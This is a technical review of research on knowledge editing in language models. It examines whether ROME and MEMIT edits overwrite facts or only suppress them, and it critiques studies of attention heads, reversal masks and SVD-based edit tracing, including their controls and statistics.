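A model that fails a two-step question after an edit may still be using the original fact, or it may have lost that fact but be unable to use the new one in the next step. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* favours the second explanation. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of multi-step ones. The researchers call the edited facts "orphaned facts", which the model can recall but cannot reason with because the components that would pass them to the next step have not changed.

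They support this with an experiment on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large. Training all MLP blocks gave 58.9% accuracy on direct questions and 26.0% on multi-step ones. Training the components their method selected, including attention, raised these figures to 73.2% and 67.7%. The low multi-step score after training every MLP block suggests that old copies in the deeper blocks may not be the only obstacle. However, that training might also have left those copies in place, since Zhang and colleagues' direct prompts changed the deeper layers without much benefit for multi-step questions. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

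*STEAM* also suggests that errors after an edit can come from how the new fact is written into the model. It adds a term to ROME's search for the new value that makes the hidden states in layers 13 to 17 more like those of known facts with the same answer. Accuracy on questions that build on the edited fact rose slightly, from 32.4% to 37.0%, even though the method still edited a single early layer of GPT-J and did not try to remove copies of the old fact from later layers.

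The wrong answer can help distinguish the explanations. Yao and colleagues changed the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the currency and capital of his home country. The unedited model had answered both questions correctly, but the edited one answered "China" to both. Similarly, a model edited to place Barcelona in Portugal might answer "Portugal" instead of "Lisbon" when asked for the capital of the city's country. It would be repeating the new fact instead of taking the second step, so its error would not be evidence that "Spain" survived. Zhang and colleagues' results for edits in the first steps may include such errors, because nearly two thirds of the edited model's answers were neither the new answer nor the original one.

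If the model answers "Madrid" to the Barcelona question, the original answer has survived in some form, but it may not come from a second copy of the fact about Spain. The model could have learned a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid and use it without working out the country. Yao and colleagues found that an unedited model could still give the right answer after they removed the words for the first step, which here would leave "The capital city of Barcelona is". If the model relies on such an association, "Madrid" comes from a different fact, which the edit was not meant to change.

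Zhang and colleagues found that removing "Spain" made "Madrid" less likely, which is evidence against such shortcuts for the questions they tested. But they did this before the edit, on questions selected because GPT-J could answer them. Repeating the experiment on an edited model would be more informative if "Spain" were replaced with "France" in the hidden state. If the answer changed to "Paris", that would show that the model still looks up a capital from the country it has inferred, and that its "Madrid" came from that lookup. If the answer stayed "Madrid", it would more likely come from a direct association with Barcelona.

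## Attention heads that still produce the original answer

Because ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, an edited model may still contain attention heads that can supply the original answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* looked for such heads in edited models that had reverted to their original answers. It found several in the later layers, and removing them made the original answers less likely. The paper concludes that these heads "encapsulate the original knowledge". But every prompt that made a model revert also contained the original answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt.

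### Prompts that bring the original answer back

The researchers edited Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. One edit changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, so that the model completed "Tim Cook is employed by" with "BBC". They then added a prefix to the prompt. Some prefixes repeated the original answer, for example "Apple" ten times, and others contained up to three sentences from Wikipedia's summary of that answer. A third kind were questions about the original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

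After ROME edits to CounterFact facts, Llama reverted to the original answer on 62% of the test prompts with repetition, 55% of those with a Wikipedia summary and 38% of those with a question. It reverted more often after AlphaEdit edits when the prompt had a Wikipedia summary, at 73%.

The researchers built the test set by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, keeping only the cases in which the model reverted to the original answer, and merging the three collections. These figures therefore don't measure how often edits fail in general. The paper doesn't report how many cases the researchers discarded.

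### Swapping hidden states between two runs

To find where the prefix takes effect, the researchers ran each edited model on the plain prompt and again on the prefixed one. They then repeated the plain run, but replaced one token's hidden state after one layer with the same token's state from the prefixed run:

h(l) ← ĥ(l)

Here h(l) is the state after layer l in the plain run, and ĥ(l) is the same layer's state in the prefixed run. After the swap, the rest of the model ran as usual. If the swap changes the answer, the swapped state carries some of the prefix's effect.

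They did this at every layer for two tokens, the last subject token ("Cook") and the last prompt token ("by"). Swaps at "Cook" made the new answer less likely, mainly in the earlier layers. Swaps at "by" mattered mainly in the later layers, where they made the original answer more likely than the new one. The paper calls this effect in the later layers the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. After the last layer, the model's prediction depends only on the state at "by", so swapping that state reproduces the prefixed run's prediction exactly. The researchers had selected prompts on which this prediction was often the original answer. More informatively, swaps at "by" in earlier layers did not have this effect, so the last token evidently receives a strong "Apple" signal only in the later layers.

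### Little sign of the original answer at the subject

The prefix could weaken the new answer at "Cook", strengthen the original one there, or both. The researchers checked this with the logit lens. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama, the new answer had a lower probability at "Cook" with the prefix than without it. The prefix may have changed the key at "Cook", as rephrasing a prompt can.

They found no matching rise of the original answer. Even in the prefixed runs, the original answer ranked below the new one at "Cook" throughout the earlier layers. They take this as evidence that hardly any of the original knowledge accumulates there. This counts against the idea that the edit leaves a strong copy of "Apple" at the subject that could later return.

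However, the lens works poorly at this token. The paper plots the ranks of both answers on a scale in the thousands and tens of thousands, out of Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so neither answer was near the top. Even in the unedited models that Geva and colleagues studied, the correct answer ranked low at the subject. A rank below the new answer's therefore doesn't show that the original answer is absent. The paper doesn't compare the original answer's rank after the edit with its rank before the edit, or with the ranks of other answers of the same type.

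### From attention blocks to single heads

The researchers applied the logit lens to the vectors entering and leaving each block to see which blocks bring "Apple" to the last token. The original answer was less probable in the output than in the input at every MLP block, but much more probable in the output at some later attention blocks, including the one in layer 27 of ROME-edited Llama.

For attention, the comparison with the input means little. The researchers used the vector that enters the block's output matrix, W_O, as the input. This vector is the separate heads' results concatenated. Only W_O converts these results into the form of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect the lens to show "Apple" before that step, whatever the heads are doing. The reading after W_O is more meaningful because the block adds that vector to the hidden state.

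They then set the outputs of selected late attention blocks to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the swap. The original answer no longer overtook the new one, so the late shift toward the original answer depends on these blocks.

The researchers next looked at individual heads. The output of head i in a given layer is z = W_O,i x, where x is the head's result and W_O,i is its part of the output matrix. They calculated the probability that the lens assigns to the original answer from z alone, and selected every head for which it exceeded 0.1. The first version of *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* explains this threshold as a compromise between the risk of missing important heads and that of including irrelevant ones.

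Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero on prefixed prompts changed the two answers' average probabilities as follows, in per cent:

| Model and edit | Original answer, heads active | Heads silenced | New answer, heads active | Heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
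| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The heads contribute to the original answer, but they aren't its only source. Even without them, the original answer was still more likely than the new one on average in all six cases.

In Llama, a few heads account for most of the effect. After ROME edits, silencing only the heads above a threshold of 0.3 lowered the original answer's probability by 19.6 points, almost as much as the 21.6 points in the table. In the smaller Qwen model, the same restriction reduced the effect from 21.3 points to 9.0, so the contribution is spread over more heads.

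The rise in the new answer's probability is weaker evidence than it seems, because probabilities must sum to one, so when "Apple" loses probability, other tokens gain it. If silencing the heads had lowered only the original answer's score in ROME-edited Llama, the new answer would have risen from 16.5% to roughly 25%, estimated from averages. It rose to 20.7%, less than its proportional share. So in Llama, the heads don't seem to have been specifically suppressing the new answer. In Qwen, the new answer gained about its proportional share after ROME edits to the 7B model and more than that in the other three cases.

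Removing these heads' outputs was also likely to weaken the original answer because the researchers had chosen heads whose outputs favoured it. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing the outputs of an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the change comes from damaging late attention in general.

### Singular vectors in one head

The researchers also broke down each head's output matrix using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

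W_O,i = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction v_k is in the head's result x, multiplies this by a strength σ_k, and writes the product along the direction u_k. The head's output is therefore

z = Σ_k λ_k u_k, with λ_k = σ_k v_kᵀx

The vectors u_k are called left singular vectors. A head in Llama 3 8B has up to 128 of them. They are the same for every prompt, and only the coefficients λ_k change.

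The researchers removed one vector at a time from z and measured how far the lens's probability for the original answer fell. They kept the 5% of vectors with the largest effect, about six per head, added them together, weighted by their coefficients, and applied the lens to the sum. For head 20 in layer 27 of ROME-edited Llama, the original answer was among the top five tokens in 64.4% of cases and the new answer in 4.5%. With 10% of the vectors, the rates were 72.0% and 3.8%. The rates were much lower for some heads, such as head 27 in layer 23, which had 6.1% for the original answer and 0% for the new one.

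After ROME edits to Llama, removing the top 5% of these vectors lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing the top 20% lowered it to 43.4%. The new answer's probability rose from 16.1% to 20.5% and 25.1%, respectively.

The comparison of decoding rates is partly circular. The researchers chose vectors that raised the original answer's probability, then found that these vectors encode the original answer better than the new one. For a fairer comparison, they could also choose the vectors that most raise the new answer's probability and measure how often those decode to the new answer.

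The decoding rates also do not show that the fact is stored in the output matrix. The vectors u_k are fixed, and x determines how the head combines them. If x already encodes "Apple", the matrix only has to translate it into the form of the residual stream, and "Apple" would decode just as well from a head that holds no information about Tim Cook.

### Recalling a fact or copying a word

A head gets x by collecting information from the tokens it attends to. In the prefixed prompt, these tokens include ten copies of "Apple". If a head gave each copy 5% of its attention, half its attention would be on the original answer, and it could produce "Apple" without using any stored fact about Tim Cook.

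Unedited models do copy words in this way. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on factual questions preceded by unrelated context. The models gave higher probabilities to words from the context, even when the context was a single random word such as "Promotion". The researchers call this contextual entrainment and traced it to 3% to 10% of the attention heads. Turning off these heads largely removed it.

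The context doesn't have to be about the subject of the question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it makes the wrong answer, "Tokyo", more likely in the second. They measured the model's preference as a difference between two scores:

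M = score of the right answer − score of the copied answer

In the cases analysed, the added distracting sentence lowered M by 3.86 on average. Silencing 80 heads, selected using many kinds of relation, then raised M by about 1.5 times that amount.

Silencing heads in these unedited models thus made a word from the context less likely and the answer the model would otherwise have given more likely. The experiment on edited models showed the same pattern, where "Apple" was the word from the context and "BBC" was the answer to the plain prompt. Copying alone could produce this pattern, even if the edit had left no trace of the original fact.

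Five of the six heads whose decoding rates the paper reports for ROME-edited Llama are also in its list for MEMIT-edited Llama. We would expect this overlap whether the heads copy words from any prompt or have always helped to recall facts and neither method changed them, so the heads' locations also don't show which explanation is right. Holmov and colleagues argue that edits themselves succeed through attention, so an active late head isn't by itself a sign of the old fact.

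Some evidence makes pure copying a less certain explanation. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, words from the context usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, which rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Even at the top of both ranges, such a word reaches only 10%, far below the 57% average for original answers after ROME edits to Llama. But the editing experiment used much stronger prefixes, with up to ten repetitions or a question about the edited fact. Its test set also favoured cases where the prefixes worked.

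The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports that in 26 models, whole sentences from a prompt also become more likely, even false ones, and that the effect weakens as models grow. If copying were the whole explanation, one might expect larger models to revert less often after editing. But after MEMIT edits, the larger Qwen model reverted on 74% of prompts with Wikipedia prefixes, compared with 35% for the smaller one. The edits may have been weaker in the larger model, and the selection of test cases makes any comparison of rates unreliable.

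### Controls that could separate the two

The paper has no control that separates copying from recall. All three kinds of prefix contain the original answer, and the researchers didn't test prefixes that named another answer of the same type.

In the Tim Cook example, this would mean replacing ten copies of "Apple" with ten copies of "Google". If the edited model answers "Google" about as often as it answered "Apple", copying is enough to explain the result. If it answers "Apple" after the "Apple" prefix much more often than it answers "Google" after the "Google" prefix, something in the model still favours "Apple". If the "Google" prefix makes "Apple" rank above other companies, copying cannot explain that result, because "Apple" is not in the prompt.

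A more natural version of the test, based on Zheng and Shi's design, could use the prefix "Sundar Pichai is employed by Google", a true statement about another subject. Testing the unedited model with the same prefix would also show how often copying displaces a learned answer. If "Google" replaces the learned "Apple" as easily as it replaces the inserted "BBC", reversion under a prefix isn't a weakness specific to edited facts.

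One can also divide a head's output according to where it came from. Since x is a weighted sum over tokens,

z = Σ_j α_j W_O,i W_V,i γ(h_j)

where α_j is the attention the head gives to token j, W_V,i is the matrix that transforms the token's state for this head, and γ again rescales the state. The researchers could apply the lens separately to the part from the prefix and the part from "Tim Cook". If "Apple" appears only in the prefix's part, the head is copying. A reading from the subject's part would be better evidence of recall, but not proof, because "Cook" comes after the prefix and may already have picked up "Apple" from it. Blocking attention from "Tim Cook" to the prefix would rule this out.

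The paper doesn't compare the heads' activity on prompts that brought the original answer back with their activity on prompts that didn't, though its test set would allow this. The set contains facts that had reverted after at least one of the three methods, and after ROME edits to Llama, 45% of the prompts with Wikipedia summaries did not bring the original answer back. If the same heads promote "Apple" just as strongly on these prompts, their activity alone can't explain why the original answer returned on the others. The difference might come from how much the prefix weakens the new answer at the subject.

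### The same analysis on unlearned models

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on models trained to forget. For each of the first 50 targets in RWKU, a dataset for testing unlearning, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B using gradient ascent, which makes the target's text less likely. They kept the questions that the unlearned model declined to answer, for example by replying that it had no information.

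For each question, they then used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen output more likely, to look for a suffix that would bring back the original answer. They kept only the cases where this worked, which left a test set of 50 questions about 26 targets.

The logit lens again showed some heads promoting the original answer, mostly in later layers. Their readings were lower than in the edited models, and the researchers reduced the selection threshold from 0.1 to 0.02. Removing the top 5% of singular vectors from these heads lowered the original answer's average probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing 10% lowered it to 29.0%.

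This setting reduces the copying problem, because a GCG suffix doesn't have to contain the answer. The paper doesn't report whether any of the suffixes did. But the search used the original answer as its target, and a strong enough suffix might also make the model give a false answer it never learned. To show that the suffixes recover knowledge, the researchers would have to search for suffixes of the same length that produce wrong answers of the same type. If those were just as easy to find and worked through the same heads, the late heads would help produce whatever answer the prompt pushes the model towards.

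## One mask that reverses many different edits

The prefixes that made edited models revert contained the original answer, so the models could have copied it. Holmov and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the edited matrix instead of the prompt. They looked for one set of weights to switch off in every edited model, whatever fact the edit had changed. Switching off these weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of edits that were not used to choose the weights. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress original answers rather than overwrite them.

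### Training one mask on thousands of edits

A mask K is a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. The masked model uses the entry-by-entry product of the two:

Ŵ ⊙ K

A one in the mask keeps the edited weight, and a zero removes it. A zero therefore removes the original weight along with the edit's change, so the mask does not restore the old matrix W.

For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations, each producing its own version of Ŵ. During training, each prompt ran through the model with the Ŵ from its edit, multiplied by a mask shared across all the edits. Gradient descent changed only the mask. The same mask therefore had to reverse both the Eiffel Tower edit and an edit to somebody's native language.

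The training objective combines three loss terms:

L = β L_KL + max(0, L_sparsity − 0.10) + max(0, L_restoration + 3)

- L_restoration is −[log P(o) − log P(o*)], which is negative when the masked model prefers the original answer. Its term in the objective falls to zero once the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one (e³ ≈ 20).
- L_sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes. It adds to the loss only above 10%.
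- L_KL measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the unedited model's. It discourages masks that flip the answer by damaging the model. The factor β sets its weight.

Gradient descent can't work with mask entries that jump between zero and one, so the entries took intermediate values during training. The researchers then rounded them, using a different threshold for each model. This is probably why one mask removed more than 10% of the weights.

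For MEMIT, the researchers instead edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a batch of 1,000 other facts. In each model, they therefore trained the MEMIT mask on one edited matrix and tested it on one other.

### Results on unseen edits

Without a mask, the original answer outscored the new one in 7.2% of MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and in less than 2% of edits in the other five cases. The masks had these results, in per cent except for perplexity:

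| Model and edit | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer ahead, training edits | Original answer ahead, unseen edits | Same top prediction as unedited model, unseen edits | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
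| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Here it was measured on 70,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. ROME edits damaged GPT-2 XL considerably, and the mask repaired much of the damage. In the most extreme case, a single edit had raised perplexity to nearly 22 million, and the mask brought it down to 55. After MEMIT edits, which did little damage, the mask raised perplexity slightly in all three models.

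The researchers also tested the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten relations that were not in the training data. The original answer ranked above the new one for 77% of these edits in GPT-2 XL, but only 59% in Llama.

### What the unseen edits rule out

In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask did almost as well on unseen edits as on the training edits, and not much worse on unseen relations. Memorising the original answers can't explain this result, so the mask must act on something that the edits have in common. Memorisation was a concern because the researchers trained the mask to favour original answers, and the edited matrix has about ten million weights, which gives the mask far more entries than there were training edits.

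The mask could still have learned to favour common answers. The 1,700 unseen ROME edits have only 204 different original answers, so each answer occurs about eight times on average. Many of these answers probably also occur in the training edits, since both sets come from the same ten relations. The results on unseen relations make this explanation less likely for GPT-2 XL, but Llama's 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

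A more serious problem is that the main score compares only two answers. If the mask only weakens "Rome", then "Paris" has to beat one wrong answer that the model rated as unlikely before the edit, but not "London" or "Madrid". When Meng and colleagues tested the unedited GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, it gave the original answer a higher probability than the false one in about 78% of records. A score of 82% is therefore about what one would expect from an unedited model, but it doesn't mean that the model would complete 82% of the prompts correctly. Holmov and colleagues report neither the unedited models' scores on their own test facts nor the effect of removing the same number of weights at random.

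Comparing top predictions is a stricter test. On unseen edits, the masked model's most probable next word matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases, compared with at most 14% without the mask. If the edit had also changed the ranking of the other words, weakening "Rome" would not be enough to restore the original top prediction.

However, the unedited model's top prediction is often not the original answer. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045 before editing, so on many prompts its top word was probably something like "the". In the MEMIT results for GPT-2 XL, the top prediction matched the unedited model's in 78% of unseen edits, but the original answer outscored the new one in only 74%. So in at least 4% of edits, the top prediction matched even though the new answer outscored the original one, which means the unedited model's top prediction was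 not the original answer.

The low probabilities also suggest that GPT-2 XL had never learned many of the test facts well. By comparison, the facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing had an average probability of 27%. Separate results for facts that the unedited model completed correctly would be much better evidence that knowledge survived.

The probabilities for Llama 3.2 are stranger. The original answers averaged about 0.00002 before editing, and the new answers reached only 0.0002 after ROME edits. When Wang and colleagues used the same editing software on the larger Llama 3 8B, the new answers averaged 0.98. Edits to Llama 3.2 also changed its top prediction in more than 99% of cases, which is hard to explain if the new answers remained so improbable. The reported Llama 3.2 probabilities may be for the wrong token, for example a name without its usual preceding space.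 If so, the scores compare two tokens that the model would hardly ever produce at that point.

### The weights that the mask removes

Only 18% of the weights the mask removed in GPT-2 XL were among those that ROME had changed strongly, though one might expect a larger share if the edits all depended on the same few weights. The paper gives the average size of the change as 18.47 for all weights in the matrix and 1.85 for the removed ones. These are presumably norms over each whole set. A set with a tenth of the weights would have a norm of about 5.8 if its weights had changed as much as the rest, so the removed weights changed about a third as much as average.

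Removing a weight that the edit hardly changed mainly removes its original value. If the changes at these positions are small compared with the original weights, the mask subtracts nearly the same matrix from every edited model:

Ŵ ⊙ K = Ŵ − Ŵ ⊙ (1 − K) ≈ Ŵ − W ⊙ (1 − K)

This would explain how one mask can work on thousands of edits, but it weakens the claim that ROME and MEMIT target a common subset of weights, because the same subtraction could counteract many edits even if they had not changed the removed weights much.

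There is better evidence that edits to different facts disturb some of the same dimensions of the layer's output. The mask removes weights mainly from a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions, including 74.6% of the weights for dimension 214, while most dimensions lose less than 10%. In the dimensions that lose the most weights, the edited model's average activations diverged from the unedited model's after the edited layer, and the mask moved them back.

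The mask was compared with simpler rules for choosing weights. One rule, removing the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, made the original answer score higher than the new one in over 90% of cases. This rule involves no training on original answers, so training alone can't explain why they return. But it also removes a large part of the edit, so, as with subtracting the whole update, the original answer could return whether or not the edit had replaced it at that layer.

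### Editing with the mask in place

Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask while ROME was making new edits. The share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%, and the drop was similar across relations. They conclude that the part of the matrix that the mask affects is necessary for edits to succeed.

The fall to 38% is large. Unedited GPT-2 XL already prefers the new answer in 22% of CounterFact records, so ROME was having little effect. But this test is similar to the reversal test, because the researchers had trained the mask to make edited matrices favour the original answers, and it presumably remained active when they measured the new edits' success. On unseen edits made without the mask, the new answer had stayed ahead in 18% of cases. This rose to 38% when the mask was present during editing, so ROME may have compensated for the mask to some extent.

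ROME's update is also calculated as if every weight in the matrix can change. If a mask then removes some of them, the matrix no longer returns the intended value v* for the edited key. A fairer test of whether the masked weights are necessary would recalculate the update using only the remaining weights. One could also edit a neighbouring layer, which the mask leaves untouched. Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in nearly every layer of GPT-J they tried, so the masked weights are probably not necessary for editing in general.

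### Splitting the answer's score between attention and MLP blocks

To find out how edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block adds to an answer's score. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can divide the score of a token t into separate contributions:

score(t) ≈ u_t · h(0) + Σ_l [u_t · a(l) + u_t · m(l)]

Here u_t is the row of the output matrix W_U for that token, h(0) is the starting vector, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l. The equation is approximate because it ignores the rescaling before the output matrix. This is the logit lens applied to each block's output.

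The researchers averaged these contributions over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP block in the layer that ROME edits contributed 0.13 to the original answer before the edit and 4.55 to the new answer after it, about 35 times as much. Attention blocks in the following layers also contributed much more to the new answer than they had to the original one. In Llama, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and attention contributions rose sharply only in layers 19 to 21.

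MEMIT had smaller effects at each edited layer, but the later rise in attention contributions was similar. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed the strong signal at the edited layer and reduced later attention contributions. In Llama, it completely removed the late rise in attention contributions.

Later MLP blocks made broadly similar contributions for original and edited facts. The researchers infer that these blocks continue to encode the original knowledge. But the similarity can also mean that the blocks now support the new answer as strongly as they used to support the original one. For example, a block might add 0.5 to "Paris" before the edit and 0.5 to "Rome" after it.

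Only the contribution to "Paris" in the edited model could provide evidence that the original fact is still stored. The paper plots this contribution for MEMIT, but doesn't compare it with contributions to other wrong answers such as "London". In Llama, the MLP contributions are not consistently similar. They rise for the new answer in layers 20 to 22 and fall again when the mask removes the attention signal. The researchers attribute the rise to attention. The rise and fall suggest that these MLP blocks mainly strengthen whichever answer they receive from attention.

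### Excess attention as mechanism or side effect

Holmov and colleagues call the rise in attention contributions "overattention" and argue that it is how edits succeed, unlike earlier work that treated it as a side effect. But their measurement doesn't separate how strongly a head attends to a token from what information it gets from that token.

For example, suppose a head gives "Tower" half its attention both before and after an edit. If the vector it takes from "Tower" would, at full attention, add 0.2 to the score of "Rome" before the edit and 4 after it, the head's contribution rises 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, without any excess attention. We would expect this effect from any edit that writes "Rome" strongly into the hidden state at "Tower".

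Wang and colleagues measured attention weights to study errors on questions unrelated to the edit, such as giving the tower's new location when asked its colour. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the right answer on 12% of these questions, down from 80%. In some heads, a larger increase in attention to the subject's last token went with a higher probability of the wrong answer.

They then ran the edited model with attention weights copied from the unedited one in ten consecutive layers. This cut the probability of wrongly repeating the new answer by about 90% on unrelated questions about the subject, and by 54% on questions about another subject that followed a statement of the edited fact. Excess attention therefore causes many of these errors. The researchers did not report the same swap on the edited prompt, which would have shown how much the edit itself relies on changed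 attention weights.

But they did test whether edits still succeed when the search for v* discourages excess attention. Their method adds a penalty for any head that attends to the subject more than every head in that layer did before the edit. In GPT-J, this had the following effects on ROME edits, in per cent:

| Measure | ROME | ROME with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with the new answer ahead on the edited prompt | 99.9 | 99.8 |
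| Average probability of the new answer on the edited prompt | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Average probability of the new answer on paraphrases | 76.9 | 53.7 |
| Unrelated questions about the subject with the right answer ahead | 11.9 | 27.8 |

The penalty made almost no difference on the edited prompt, so much of the excess attention seems unnecessary for the edit itself, though it may help the new answer carry over to paraphrases. The model still did much worse on unrelated questions than before the edit, so the penalty may not have removed all the excess attention.

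Wang and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in an experiment reported in their paper's appendix. For 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, they blocked gradients through the attention weights during the search for v*. The search could still change what heads obtained from the subject, but it could no longer optimize for making them attend to it more.

In about half the cases, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%. For the other half, the share of edits that made the new answer more probable than the original fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Ordinary ROME edits had also tended to change attention most for these harder facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that optimising attention is a shortcut that forces the new answer into the output when the model does not learn it easily.

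This result counts against excess attention as the general mechanism of ROME edits. For about half the facts, the search did not need to optimise attention, and for the rest, optimising it helped. The result is not conclusive because the new value could have attracted extra attention by accident, and the paper doesn't report the attention weights for these edits. It also comes from only 100 edits to one model.

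### "Not erased" from where?

The claim that knowledge "is not erased" could refer to the edited layer or to the whole model. The unseen edits provide some support for the claim about the whole model. The mask contains no information about an unseen subject, so if masking restores that subject's original answer ahead of other plausible answers, the information must have come from the edited model. The agreement in top predictions suggests this happens for at least some facts, but the paper doesn't show for how many.

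The results leave unclear whether the original answer comes from what remains of the old value in the edited layer or from other layers and tokens that the edit did not change. One of the simpler rules tested, removing entire rows or columns of the matrix, had to remove 90% to 100% of the weights to put the original answer ahead of the new one in 90% of cases. The researchers tried both setting the removed weights to zero and restoring their old values, but they don't give separate figures for this rule. If the figure holds for zeros, it is evidence against the edited layer as the main source, since the layer would then contribute almost nothing. This evidence is limited because the original answer only has to beat the new one, not every other possible answer.

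Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts. Suppression may contribute, but two-step questions like the one about Barcelona don't name the edited subject, so the edited layers may never produce the suppressing signal.

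## Recovering the original answer through the weights or the prompt

Holmov and colleagues used thousands of original answers to train their mask. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed edits using only the edited model's weights, without any original answers. They wanted a defence against people who edit a model to spread misinformation and then share it. Anyone who downloads such a model has neither the original weights nor a record of the changes.

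### Why an edit ends up in the largest components

The method relies on singular value decomposition, which also served to take apart the outputs of attention heads. For the edited matrix, it gives this sum:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term, or component, is a rank-one matrix with a strength σᵢ. It maps the part of the incoming key that lies along vᵢ to an output along uᵢ. The strongest component comes first.

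A ROME update is also a matrix of rank one. Suppose the original matrix has components of strength 10, 6 and 3, and the update has strength 50. If the update's directions are at right angles to the original ones, the edited matrix has components of strength 50, 10, 6 and 3, and the first is exactly the update. An update of strength 8 would come second, so removing only the first component would delete original content and leave the edit in place. Real updates overlap with the original directions, so the edit can be spread across several components.

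Youssef and colleagues expected ROME's updates to be strong, because a change to one matrix has to outweigh the rest of the model to produce the new answer. To check this, they measured the cosine similarity between the update's rows and each component's rows, where 1 means the same direction. The first component scored 0.98 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, the first scored 0.77 and the second 0.45. In Llama 3 8B, the first scored only 0.20, and the next three were closer to the update. This comparison covers only one of the two directions that make up a rank-one matrix.

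Another of their experiments shows how prominent the new answer is in the edited weights. They used 600 edited matrices to train one of the model's layers to name the new answer when given a meaningless input instead of a prompt. After ROME edits, the model named the new answer correctly for 99.7% of edits from unseen relations in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Llama 3. After AlphaEdit edits, it did so in less than 1% of such cases. AlphaEdit restricts its update to directions that the facts to be preserved hardly use, which probably makes the edit less prominent.

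### What returns when the largest components go

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues deleted the strongest components of the edited matrix and kept the rest. They tested this on 310 separate ROME edits from CounterFact, counting how often the model's most probable next token was again the one the unedited model had given. The results in per cent were:

| Model | Match after removing one component | Best match | Components removed for best match | Edited model's prediction still on top |
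|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

The first column largely follows the similarities. One component is enough for most edits to GPT-2 XL but hardly any to Llama 3. The other probabilities also moved back towards the unedited model's. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, fell from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen.

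A short calculation shows what remains of the matrix. Deleting the first component has the same effect as removing everything that the matrix writes along u₁:

Ŵ − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)Ŵ

Here I is the identity matrix. A ROME edit adds one term to the old matrix, so that Ŵ = W + δaᵀ. If u₁ points along δ, multiplying Ŵ by I − u₁u₁ᵀ removes this term and leaves (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)W, which is the old matrix without its output along that one direction. The output has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL, so this removes little of the old matrix.

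When the first component closely matches the update, the method comes close to subtracting the edit, so we can't tell from the 94.5% whether the edit suppressed the original answer or replaced it. The result does show that someone with only the edited weights can often rebuild a model that behaves like the original, which matters if the edit was meant to delete something.

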